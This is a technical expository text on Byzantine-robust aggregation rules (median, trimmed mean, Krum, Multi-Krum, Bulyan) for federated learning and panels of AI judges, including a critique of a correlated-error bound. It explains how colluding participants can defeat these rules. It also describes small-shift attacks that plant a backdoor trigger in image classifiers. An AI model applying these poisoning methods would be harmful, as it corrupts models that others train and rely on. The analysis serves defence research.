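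The two rules differ when the honest scores vary together. Suppose three honest judges report (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the faulty one again reports (0, 5). The geometric median is (2, 2), which is the mean of the honest reports. The coordinate-wise median is (1.5, 2.5), which gives the two attributes different scores even though each honest judge scored them equally.

The coordinate-wise median may not be a mixture of the honest reports, even when no judge is faulty. If three judges each divide one point among three attributes and report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate is within the honest range, but any mixture of the reports would sum to one.

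*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) shows that the geometric median can also leave the region of honest mixtures. Suppose two honest judges report (0, 0) and (2, 0), and a faulty one reports (1, 3). The geometric median is about (1, 0.58), so the second attribute gets a positive score although both honest judges gave it zero. The paper also shows that the geometric median's distance from the centre of the smallest ball around the honest reports is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the ball's radius.

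### What each rule needs to know about f

An operator can compute the median and the geometric median without knowing f, the number of models that will fail, but their guarantees hold only if n > 2f.

The trimmed mean needs a value of f, and a wrong value makes the output less accurate. If a panel of seven trims one score from each end but two models report 10,000, one of those scores remains and the output exceeds 2,000. Trimming too much discards honest reports, which makes the output noisier. Trimming three scores from each end leaves only the median.

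Chen and colleagues assume that the number of faulty machines is available to the server, perhaps as an estimate from past failures. Their method divides the machines into batches, averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. One faulty machine can corrupt its batch's average, so there must be more than twice as many batches as faulty machines. With 100 machines in 20 batches of five, nine faulty machines can corrupt at most nine batches, which leaves a majority clean. If the honest gradients are independent, the average of a clean batch has a fifth of the variance of a single gradient. The method reduces to the ordinary mean with one batch and to the geometric median of the individual gradients with 100.

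Using more batches allows for more faults but raises the error bound that Chen and colleagues prove. They suspect that this trade-off may come from their proof rather than from the problem. Different machines may be faulty in different rounds, as long as the number in any one round stays within the limit.

### How the error grows with dimension

A gradient can have millions of coordinates, and an attacker can shift all of them at once. Suppose that a tenth of the reports are faulty and have very high values in every coordinate, while the honest values in each coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With many reports, each coordinate's median moves by about 0.14σ. Over 10,000 coordinates, these shifts combine into a distance of about 14σ, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, d.

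The robustness coefficient does not reflect this growth because it compares the error with the spread of whole honest reports, which also grows with √d and reaches 100σ in this example. Allouah and colleagues show that a coordinate-wise rule therefore has the same guarantee in any dimension as it has for single numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) finds an extra factor of √d for the coordinate-wise median and none for the geometric median, but it uses a definition based on distances instead of squared distances. The factor appears when the proof combines the bounds for separate coordinates into a bound for the vector.

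The geometric median's distance from the truth also grows with √d. Acharya and colleagues simulated judges whose honest scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of five attributes, and replaced 30 per cent of the reports with a point far from the truth. As the number of judges increased, the error of the geometric median settled at about 0.29 instead of approaching zero. With 1,000 judges, the error grew roughly in proportion to √d as the number of attributes, d, increased.

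Yin, Chen and colleagues (*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, 2018) proved that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the trimmed mean has nearly the smallest error any method could achieve. If a fraction α of the machines is faulty, they add an error of about α times the typical error of one machine. The corresponding factor in the bound by Chen, Su and Xu is √α. When a tenth of the machines are faulty, α is 0.1 and √α is about 0.32.

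Removing the dependence on dimension requires a different rule. Acharya and colleagues mention the Tukey median, a point that lies deep within the reports from every direction. It avoids the factor of √d, but no known method computes it efficiently in high dimensions, and they treat the factor as necessary for fast computation. However, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues had shown in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) that an efficient algorithm can avoid it too. Faulty reports can move the mean far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. The algorithm therefore finds the direction with the largest variance, removes reports that stand out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. It then averages the rest. For normally distributed honest reports, the error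 is about ασ in any dimension, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Reaching that accuracy takes many more reports than coordinates. A training run with a few dozen machines and millions of parameters has far too few reports, and so does a panel of three judges scoring five attributes, although √d is only about 2.2 with five attributes.

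## Krum, Multi-Krum and the attacks that tested them

Krum outputs whichever report is closest to its nearest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues designed it in 2017 for gradients with very many coordinates, and named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Because Krum selects a whole report, it never combines coordinates from different reports, whereas the coordinate-wise median can. But if Krum selects a faulty report, the attacker controls every coordinate of the output.

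### Why the report nearest to all the others can be false

A simpler rule would select the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. For any candidate report U, this total is

n‖U − M‖² + a constant,

where M is the mean of all n reports and the constant does not depend on U. The rule therefore always selects the report nearest the mean, and anyone who can move the mean can influence the choice.

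A single faulty participant gains nothing from this. If it reports a value far from the honest ones, the mean moves only 1/n of the way towards it, and the honest reports are still nearer to the mean. Two participants can succeed by working together. Suppose eight of ten judges are honest and all report 5. One faulty judge reports 95, and the other reports 15, which is the average of the remaining nine reports:

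(8 × 5 + 95) / 9 = 15.

The mean of all ten reports is then also 15, so the rule selects the faulty report of 15. With f colluders, f − 1 send remote values and the last sends the average of all the other reports. The colluders can make the rule select any value by choosing the remote values accordingly.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered a safer rule that examines every group of n − f reports and picks the most compact group. The number of groups to check grows quickly, from 45 with ten reports, two of them faulty, to about 30 million with 30 reports, ten of them faulty.

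### How Krum scores a report

Krum avoids both problems by considering only each report's near neighbours:

1. Compute the squared distance from each report to every other report.
2. For each report, add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the report's score.
3. Output the report with the lowest score.

In the example with ten judges, each score covers six neighbours. The report of 15 is 10 points away from every honest report, so its score is 600, while the honest reports score 0. The remote value of 95 no longer affects the other reports' scores, because it isn't among their six nearest neighbours.

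On the panel of seven with f = 1, each score covers four neighbours. If the faulty model reports 10, the four nearest neighbours of 5.0 are 5.1, 4.8, 4.7 and 5.3, and the score is

0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.23.

The report of 5.1 has the next lowest score, 0.30, and the faulty report scores about 91. Krum therefore outputs 5.0, which is 0.07 below the honest mean.

A more plausible false report does more damage. If the seventh model reports 5.5, Krum's score for the 5.3 report drops to 0.21 and Krum outputs 5.3. Whatever the seventh model reports, Krum's output stays between 4.8 and 5.3, while the median stays between 5.0 and 5.1, so Krum is a poor substitute for the median when the reports are single numbers.

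The server computes the distance between every pair of reports, so Krum's running time grows with the square of the number of machines. It grows only linearly with the number of coordinates, d, which makes Krum practical for large models.

### The 2017 theorem

Blanchard and colleagues first define what a robust rule should achieve in training. Let G be the gradient that an honest machine computes from randomly drawn data, and let g be the true gradient. An aggregator F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever vectors the f faulty machines send:

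- The expected output E[F] satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where the angle brackets denote the inner product.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖, with the orders in each product adding up to r.

The first condition means that the average step lowers the training error if the step is small enough. The second keeps the output from varying too much around its average, which the convergence proof requires.

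The theorem states that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient under three assumptions:

- The honest vectors are independent and identically distributed, with mean g and E‖G − g‖² = dσ².
- There are enough reports: n > 2f + 2.
- The honest vectors are accurate enough: η(n, f) × √d × σ < ‖g‖.

The faulty vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way. The factor η is given by

η(n, f)² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)],

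and the angle by sin α = η(n, f) × √d × σ / ‖g‖.

For n = 10 and f = 2, the expression in square brackets is 8 + (12 + 28)/4 = 18, so η = 6. The typical error of an honest gradient, √d × σ, must therefore be less than a sixth of the length of the true gradient. If it is a twelfth of that length, sin α is 0.5 and α is 30 degrees.

Machines can reduce their errors by averaging over more training examples. If the gradient from one example has a typical error ten times the length of the true gradient, each of the ten machines needs more than 3,600 examples per round to satisfy the theorem. With 100 machines, 20 of them faulty, η rises to about 36, and each machine needs roughly 36 times as many examples.

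The accuracy condition eventually fails as training approaches a good model, however large the samples, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random errors remain. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence result as a guarantee that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η × √d × σ. Within that region, faulty machines can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

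### Where the assumptions enter the proof

The proof bounds the distance between Krum's expected output and g. It first compares the output with the average of the honest reports among its neighbours. Every report has n − f − 2 neighbours, at most f of which are faulty, so n > 2f + 2 ensures that at least one is honest. The proof then treats the mean of the honest neighbours as g, on the assumption that honest reports are correct on average.

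If Krum selects an honest report, its distance from other honest reports is easy to bound. The expected squared distance between two honest vectors is 2dσ², because their variances add. This relies on the vectors being independent and identically distributed.

If Krum selects a faulty report, that report must score no higher than any honest report. An honest report's score may include distances to faulty neighbours, but the distances to other honest reports limit how large these can be. Each score leaves out f + 1 other reports, at most f of which are faulty, so at least one omitted report is honest and at least as far away as every neighbour. The proof replaces each distance to a faulty neighbour with the distance to that honest report. The selected faulty report must therefore lie within a distance of its honest neighbours that depends only on how far apart the honest reports are.

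Adding up the cases gives

‖E[F] − g‖² ≤ η² × dσ².

The accuracy condition makes this distance shorter than g itself, so the expected output cannot point away from g.

The first step has a gap. Each honest report has mean g, but the values of the reports determine which ones are neighbours of Krum's choice, so the average of those neighbours may have a different mean. Suppose each honest machine reports 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so g = 1. Krum nearly always selects a 0, and most or all of its neighbours are also 0, so their average is usually well below 1. The bounds in the next subsection avoid this problem because they compare the output with the mean of all the honest reports.

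### Multi-Krum and the 2026 bounds

Krum keeps only one report, which is wasteful when most of them are honest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m reports with the lowest scores. If the seventh model on the panel reports 10, Multi-Krum with m = 6 drops that report and returns 5.07, the mean of the six honest reports. If the seventh model reports 5.5, the honest report of 4.7 has the highest score, so Multi-Krum drops it and returns 5.2.

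Blanchard and colleagues first proposed running Krum m times and removing the selected report each time. Computing the scores only once takes less computation, but they left open whether that version was resilient. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, gave a proof that it is for m up to n − f − 2, using the 2017 definition of resilience and much the same argument as for Krum. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 proof as the first for Multi-Krum. Unlike the 2019 proof, it bounds the robustness coefficient, which compares the squared distance from the honest mean with the variance of the honest reports.

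The 2026 paper scores each report by its n − f nearest reports, including itself, so it uses n − f − 1 others, one more than the 2017 definition. The paper treats the two definitions as the same, but the extra neighbour can change the result. For example, when the faulty model on the panel reports 10, the sum of squared distances is 0.48 for 5.0 and 0.46 for 5.1, so Krum outputs 5.1 instead of 5.0. The new version also requires only n > 2f, so a panel of seven can have three faulty models instead of two.

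For Krum, the new upper bound on the robustness coefficient is

(√2 + 1)² × (n − f) / (n − 2f),

where the factor (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, replaces the 6 in the earlier bound by Allouah and colleagues. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

(√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f).

The table gives the values for ten reports, two of them faulty.

| Rule | Lower bound on the coefficient | Upper bound on the coefficient |
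|---|---|---|
| Krum, earlier bounds | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| Krum, 2026 bounds | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 8, 2026 bounds | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Krum's output is at most 2.8 honest standard deviations from the honest mean, and Multi-Krum's at most 2.1. The ranges in the table overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust in the worst case. However, Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it beat Krum, including some in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the original paper.

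#### How the bounds work

The upper bound for Krum follows from two observations. First, the average squared distance between two honest reports, counting each report's zero distance to itself, is twice the honest variance V. The lowest score divided by n − f is therefore at most 2V. Second, the n − f reports nearest to the report Krum selects must include at least n − 2f honest ones, because only f reports are faulty.

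The root-mean-square distance of those honest reports is at most √(2V(n − f)/(n − 2f)) from Krum's choice and at most √(V(n − f)/(n − 2f)) from the honest mean. Adding these two limits and squaring the sum gives the bound on the squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest mean.

This argument holds for any set of numbers or vectors, whether or not the honest reports are independent or correct on average. However, it only limits the distance to the honest mean.

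The lower bound on Krum's error comes from an example in which six of ten reports are 0 and four are 1. Krum returns 0. If the two faulty reports are among the zeros, the honest reports are four zeros and four ones, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Krum's error is then 0.5, or one standard deviation of the honest reports.

The upper bound also improves the 2017 theorem, at least for the version of Krum with the extra neighbour. If the honest reports are independent and correct on average, their mean has expectation g, and their variance V is on average (1 − 1/(n − f)) × dσ². For a rule whose coefficient is at most κ, it follows that

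‖E[F] − g‖² ≤ κ × (1 − 1/(n − f)) × dσ².

For ten machines, two of them faulty, the factor in front of √d × σ is now 2.6 instead of 6. For 100 machines, 20 of them faulty, it is 2.8 instead of 36. The accuracy condition therefore no longer becomes much stricter as the number of machines grows. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether their factor could be made smaller, and this result shows that it can.

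#### Guessing the number of faulty reports

An operator seldom knows f exactly, and an overestimate weakens the guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds Krum's coefficient by

6(n − f) / (n − f − f̂),

where f̂ is the number the server assumes and f is the true number. With two faulty reports among ten, the bound is 8 if the server assumes two and 12 if it cautiously assumes four. A larger f̂ means fewer neighbours in each score, so a small group of similar reports can more easily get the lowest score.

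### One bad coordinate among a million

Krum measures distance over all coordinates together, so it can select a vector with a large error in one of them. Suppose gradients have a million coordinates, and the honest values in each have a standard deviation of σ. Two honest gradients are then about 1,414σ apart. An attacker sends the honest mean in every coordinate except one, where it adds 900σ. Krum selects this vector because it is about 1,345σ from each honest gradient, closer than they are to one another.

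In this example, the attacker can add up to about √d × σ, or 1,000σ, to a single coordinate. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, argue that convergence alone is therefore too weak a goal. The 2017 theorem guarantees that training reaches a flat region of the loss, but a neural network's loss has many such regions, and some correspond to poor models. An attacker who can push one parameter a long way may be able to steer training into one of those.

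Their remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a trimmed mean:

1. Run Krum, set the selected report aside, and repeat with the remaining reports until n − 2f have been set aside.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected reports and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

In the example, the median of the altered coordinate is near the honest values, so the average leaves out the value shifted by 900σ. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which means Step 1 selects at least 2f + 3 reports. At most f of these are faulty, so the honest majority keeps every median within the honest range. Tolerating one faulty machine requires at least seven machines in total, and tolerating ten requires 43.

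Damaskinos and colleagues call the resulting property strong resilience. It requires each coordinate of the output to be close to the same coordinate of some honest gradient, with an expected difference of order 1/√d. They added these rules to TensorFlow and measured an overhead of 19 per cent for Multi-Krum and 43 per cent for Bulyan, compared with the unmodified version.

Multi-Bulyan, a later variant, uses more of the honest reports. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019), its speed relative to plain averaging depends on the fraction of honest machines, (n − f)/n. It therefore approaches the speed of averaging when nearly all machines are honest.

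### Small shifts inside the honest spread

Baruch and colleagues defeated Krum and Bulyan without sending extreme values. In their attack, all the faulty machines send the same vector, the estimated honest mean plus z standard deviations in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks unusual, but the shift points in the same direction in every round.

To choose z for the trimmed mean and similar rules, the attacker works out how many honest values must lie beyond its own. Suppose 24 of 50 machines are faulty. The attacker needs two honest machines with values beyond its own to form a majority of 26, so it looks for the value that about 4 per cent of the machines are likely to exceed. For a normal distribution, that value is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The attacker can choose a value farther from the mean when more of the honest values are likely to lie in the tail.

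Krum is easier to attack because a vector near the mean is unusually close to all the honest vectors. With independent normal errors in each coordinate, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ². A false vector shifted from the mean by z standard deviations in every coordinate has a squared distance of about (1 + z²)dσ² from each honest vector. If z is less than 1, the false vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another.

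Colluders also benefit from the zero distance between identical reports. Suppose ten of 51 machines are faulty and z = 1. Each score covers 39 neighbours. For a faulty report, nine of them are identical copies and 30 are honest, so the score is about 60dσ². An honest report scores about 78dσ², so Krum selects a faulty one.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small neural network that classifies CIFAR10 images with 59.6 per cent accuracy when not under attack. In one experiment, a fifth of the machines shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 24 per cent of the machines used shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor, training the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image had a bright square in its upper-left corner.

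| Rule | Loss of accuracy from the constant shift | Accuracy on normal images with the backdoor | Images with the square that received the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The losses in the second column must be relative to the original accuracy, since Krum could not lose 66 percentage points from an accuracy of 59.6 per cent. On that reading, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent with Krum and about 43 per cent with the mean. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5 per cent of the machines were faulty.

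The mean did best because it diluted the attack. When a fifth of the machines shift their reports by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, while Krum passes on the whole shift if it selects a faulty report. Bulyan's first step can concentrate the faulty reports. With 12 faulty machines out of 51, it selects 27 reports, and up to 44 per cent of those can be faulty.

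The mean is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues note that the attacker can have one machine send a huge vector, in case the server uses plain averaging, while the others continue the subtle attack. Their backdoor also worked on the mean every time when they used stronger settings on an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits.

The attack does not contradict the 2017 theorem. A shift of one standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has length √d × σ, which is within the error the theorem allows. The theorem guarantees progress only when this noise is small compared with the true gradient, so it does not cover the cases where the attack is most harmful.

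#### Momentum

With momentum, the reply by Karimireddy and colleagues to this kind of attack, each machine sends a running average of its gradients. In round t, machine i sends

mᵢ(t) = β × mᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) × gᵢ(t),

where gᵢ(t) is its new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. If the random errors are independent from round to round, averaging eventually multiplies their standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). For β = 0.9, this factor is 0.23.

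With momentum, a constant shift of σ in each coordinate is more than four times the spread of the honest reports. Krum can easily detect it because the squared distance between a faulty and an honest vector is about ten times that between two honest ones. The attacker can still get shifts of up to about 0.23σ past Krum, so momentum reduces the damage without eliminating it.

A larger β reduces the noise further but gives more weight to gradients the machine computed for older parameters. Each machine must average its gradients before aggregation, because the server can't remove the constant shift by averaging the aggregated outputs afterwards.

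### When honest machines have different data

Momentum cannot remove differences that persist from round to round, such as those between machines with different kinds of training data. These differences can make Krum discard useful gradients even if no machine is faulty, as the median did in the digit experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues.

Suppose ten honest machines each report a single number. Because they hold different data, six report 0 and four report 1, so the mean is 0.4. With f = 1, Krum returns 0 in every round, so training never uses the data on the other four machines. Larger samples would not fix this, because each machine would only estimate its own gradient more precisely.

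Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing as a remedy. In each round, the server shuffles the reports, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Each average combines reports based on different kinds of data, so the averages vary less than the original reports. Because the grouping is random, a machine whose report has little influence in one round may have more in the next.

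With buckets of two, the ten reports become five averages, each equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. If Krum is set to tolerate one faulty average, it outputs either 0 or 0.5. Its mean output over all possible groupings, with ties broken at random, is 0.33, much closer to 0.4 than before.

Bucketing reduces the number of faults the rule can tolerate, because one faulty machine can spoil a whole bucket. The 2017 version of Krum needs more than 2f + 2 buckets to tolerate f faulty machines. It could tolerate three faulty reports among the original ten, but only one when those ten are grouped into five buckets.

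Allouah and colleagues' nearest neighbour mixing replaces each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports. It achieves a similar improvement to bucketing without random groups. In this example, it averages nine reports at a time, so each 0 becomes 3/9, or 0.33, and each 1 becomes 4/9, or 0.44. Krum then returns 0.33 in every round. Unlike bucketing, mixing keeps the number of reports the same, so the limit on f does not change. Mixing requires the distance between every pair of reports, which Krum already computes.

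Both remedies still miss the mean of 0.4. Some error is unavoidable because the server has to allow for one faulty machine and cannot determine whether an unusual report comes from that machine or from an honest one with unusual data.

### Comparisons from 2025

Recent experiments show how much Krum's performance depends on whether the honest machines have similar data. *FORTA* (2025) tested Krum on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 images with 30 users, ten of them Byzantine, and data that were independent and identically distributed across users. The faulty users added noise to their updates or rescaled them, and corrupted the encoded pieces from which the server calculated distances. Krum was still more accurate than plain averaging. A modified version did better by using an error-correcting decoder to help identify the faulty users.

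*SpectralKrum* (2025) tested Krum on unequal data and found a mean accuracy of 26 to 28 per cent across several attacks, lower than that of coordinate-wise medians. The paper attributes this to Krum's reliance on honest updates forming a tight cluster, which unequal data prevent. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that Krum performed far worse than the other rules they compared, even without an attack.

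Both 2025 papers propose a replacement for Krum, so the researchers had a reason to test it in conditions where it does badly. Even so, the results suggest that Krum alone is a reasonable defence against crude faults when the honest reports are similar, but a poor one when they are not. Bulyan could not have been used in the *FORTA* experiment, because it needs at least 43 users to tolerate ten faulty ones.

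## What correlation does to the guarantees

The guarantees for medians, Krum and similar rules all have the same form: if at most f reports are faulty, the output lies within a certain distance of the honest mean. Correlation can leave such a statement true while making the output wrong, either because more than f reports fail at once or because the honest mean itself is far from the truth. Four kinds of dependence matter here:

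- Faulty reports may depend on one another and on the honest reports, as they do when attackers collude.
- Faults may occur together, so that many participants become faulty on the same question.
- Honest reports may share an error.
- A few honest reports may make the same mistake that an attacker is promoting.

### Collusion and simultaneous faults

Collusion needs no extra allowance, because the theorems already cover the best-coordinated attack.

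Simultaneous faults are a bigger problem. Suppose each of seven models is faulty on 10 per cent of questions. The median's guarantee no longer holds when four or more are faulty on the same question. If the faults are independent, this happens with probability 0.0027.

Now suppose that on half of the questions a common cause, such as a faulty parser, decides the matter for all seven models at once. On those questions either all of them fail, with probability 0.1, or none does. Each model still has a fault rate of 10 per cent, but the probability of four or more faults is now

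0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0027 = 0.051,

about 19 times higher. The theorem about the median is as true as before, but its condition fails on one question in 20 instead of one in 370. A larger panel doesn't help much. With 101 models and independent faults, a faulty majority would practically never occur, but with the common cause its probability cannot fall below 0.05.

Simultaneous faults leave more questions free of any fault. The probability of at least one fault among the seven models drops from 0.52 to 0.31. Since a single arbitrary report ruins the plain mean, the common cause makes the mean fail less often, even though it makes the median fail more often.

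### A shared error passes straight through

Adding the same vector c to every report moves the output of each of these rules by exactly c. Krum selects the same participant as before, because the distances between reports do not change. The order of the reports in each coordinate does not change either, so the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean move by c. The geometric median also moves by c, because shifting a point and all the reports together leaves the total distance from the point to the reports unchanged.

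A shared error c moves both the output and the honest mean by c, so the robustness coefficient does not reflect it. Even a rule with an excellent coefficient reproduces the error in full.

A robust rule can even discard the only correct report. Suppose six judges score an answer 4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5 because they all missed an invented reference, and a seventh judge notices the error and gives the correct score, 4.0. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the 4.0 as an extreme value and returns 4.98. The median is 5.0. The plain mean is 4.91, slightly closer to the correct score because it gives the seventh judge some weight.

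Shared error also tightens the theoretical bound while making the honest mean less accurate. For example, suppose a panel has seven reports, two of them faulty, and each honest error has variance 1.25. If the errors are independent, the variance among the five honest reports is 1.0 on average, and the bound that Bareilles and colleagues prove for Krum places the output within about 3.1 points of the honest mean. If 1.0 of the 1.25 is shared error, the honest reports differ only in the remaining error, so the variance among them drops to 0.2 and the bound shrinks to about 1.4 points. Meanwhile, the typical distance from the honest mean to the truth doubles, from 0.5 to about 1.0. An operator who judges these panels by how closely their members agree will therefore trust the less accurate one.

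### The effective number of reports

The loss of accuracy from correlation has a simple formula. Suppose that n honest reports have errors that average zero, that each error has variance v, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

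v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If m independent reports had the same individual accuracy, the variance of their mean would be v/m. The two means are equally accurate when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of reports, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows if ρ is positive. It has this ceiling because v is the sum of shared error S and each report's own error E. The variance of the mean is S + E/n, so adding reports reduces only the second term.

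| Correlation | Effective number with 7 reports | Effective number with 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.60 | 50.25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.38 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an operator who expands a panel from seven models to 100 gains the equivalent of less than a quarter of an independent report. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small test, makes 100 reports only about as informative as 50 independent ones.

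If the correlations differ between pairs, the formula still holds with the average correlation, as long as the individual variances are equal. The formula leaves out any constant error that all the models share, so it can overstate a panel's accuracy.

The effective number describes the accuracy of a mean of honest reports, and it should not replace n in the condition n > 2f. A hundred models with an effective number of two can still withstand 49 arbitrary reports in the theorem's sense, because the median stays within the range of the other 51.

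Correlation also reduces the relative loss of accuracy from using a robust rule. The median's extra variance, about 57 per cent for normal errors, applies only to the reports' own errors, not to the error they share. With S = 1, E = 0.25 and seven reports, the variance is about 1.04 for the mean and, using the same large-sample factor, 1.06 for the median. When the shared error is this large, switching to the median therefore raises the variance by only about 2 per cent and protects against malformed or hostile reports.

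### When honest mistakes join an attack

An attacker who cannot outvote the honest reports may be able to recruit some of them. Suppose the correct score for an answer is 5. Three honest models report 4.8, 5.0 and 5.3, while two others, which come from the same family and have the same blind spot, both report 7. Two faulty participants also report 7. The aggregator receives

4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 7, 7, 7, 7.

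Here n = 7 and f = 2, which satisfies even Krum's stricter condition, n > 2f + 2. But the four identical reports form a majority, so the median is 7. Each of them has three neighbours at distance zero, so Krum also returns 7, while the mean of the honest reports is 5.82.

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.16 | 0.34 | 1.16 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 6.43 | 0.61 | 1.43 |
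| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 6.66 | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| Median and Krum | 7.00 | 1.18 | 2.00 |

Krum's output is well within its guarantee, even though it is two points from the correct score. The squared distance from the output to the honest mean is 1.39, and the variance of the honest reports is 0.95, a ratio of 1.46. The upper bound on this ratio for Krum with seven reports, two of them faulty, is about 9.7.

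Neither pair could have done this alone. The median of the five honest scores is 5.3. If the two mistaken models had scored 4.9 and 5.1, the median of all seven reports would have been 5.1. Matching mistakes also help the attacker more than scattered ones. If one of the mistaken models had reported 3 instead of 7, the median of all seven would have been 5.3.

In general, f attackers control the median if f plus the number of honest reports that share one wrong value exceeds n/2. The attackers need to know which wrong value to report, but they can find out if the models are publicly available.

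The mean has the smallest error in the table only because these attackers sent plausible scores, so the example is a poor reason to go back to averaging. It does support looking for groups of models that fail together.

### Two panels with the same correlation

Operators often want to know how likely a majority vote is to be wrong, but pairwise correlation does not determine this. In the earlier example, seven models were each wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and four made a majority. When all seven shared one draw half of the time, the correlation between any two models' errors was 0.5, and the probability of a wrong majority was 0.051.

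A different panel has the same error rate and correlation. Hard questions make up 2/11 of the total, and on these each model is wrong with probability 0.55, independently of the others. No model is wrong on the remaining questions. The error rate is 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.1. Two given models are wrong together with probability 0.55² × 2/11 = 0.055, just as on the first panel, so the correlation is again 0.5. However, a majority is wrong with probability 0.61 on a hard question, and therefore with probability 0.11 over all questions.

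The range is wider still. The table shows several ways the errors of seven models can arise, all with an error rate of 0.1.

| How the errors arise | Correlation | Probability that four or more are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.0027 |
| Three random models wrong with probability 0.1575, all seven with probability 0.0325 | 0.5 | 0.0325 |
| All seven share one draw half of the time | 0.5 | 0.051 |
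| Hard questions, as above | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Four random models wrong with probability 0.1575, all seven with probability 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1675 |

The rows with probabilities of 0.0325 and 0.1675 are the extremes for this error rate and correlation. An operator who knows only the error rate and correlation can therefore conclude only that the majority is wrong on between 3 and 17 per cent of questions. At the top of that range, the majority is less accurate than a single model. To narrow the range, the operator has to count how often three, four or more models are wrong on the same question.

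### A claim to tolerate a correlation of 0.99

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a business workflow into small actions and has several language models perform each one. It groups answers that mean the same thing and chooses from the largest group. It begins with five answers per action and requests more, up to 13, if they disagree. The aim is to meet the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing, which allows at most 3.4 errors per million.

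The basic calculation assumes independent errors. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.05, at least six of 11 are wrong about 5.8 times per million, and at least seven of 13 about once per million. For errors with correlation ρ, Patel and colleagues offer a "correlated error bound" on the error of the vote:

(1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where P is the error of the vote when the answers are independent. They conclude that a panel of 11 with p = 0.05 can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard.

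Their own formula contradicts this. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives an error of about 0.025, or 25,000 per million, which is more than 7,000 times the target. The mistake lies in solving for ρ. If T is the target error, the condition (1 − ρ)P + ρp ≤ T means that

ρ ≤ (T − P) / (p − P).

The paper instead gives the maximum correlation as (p − T)/(p − P), which is one minus the correct expression. The paper's formula gives the smallest share of actions on which the errors must be independent, but the paper treats it as the largest share on which they may be common. With 11 answers, P is above T, so the panel misses the target even at zero correlation. With 13, the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

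The paper reports correlations far above that: 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of its sampling, and about 0.08 between different model families. At 0.08, the formula gives roughly 4,000 errors per million with 13 answers, about 12 times fewer than one small model's 50,000. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the 14,700-fold improvement the paper claims.

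The formula is not a true upper bound either, because its proof assumes that the models either all share one outcome or all err independently. This is only one of many ways to produce a given correlation. For seven models with an error rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.051, but the value for the panel with hard questions is 0.11.

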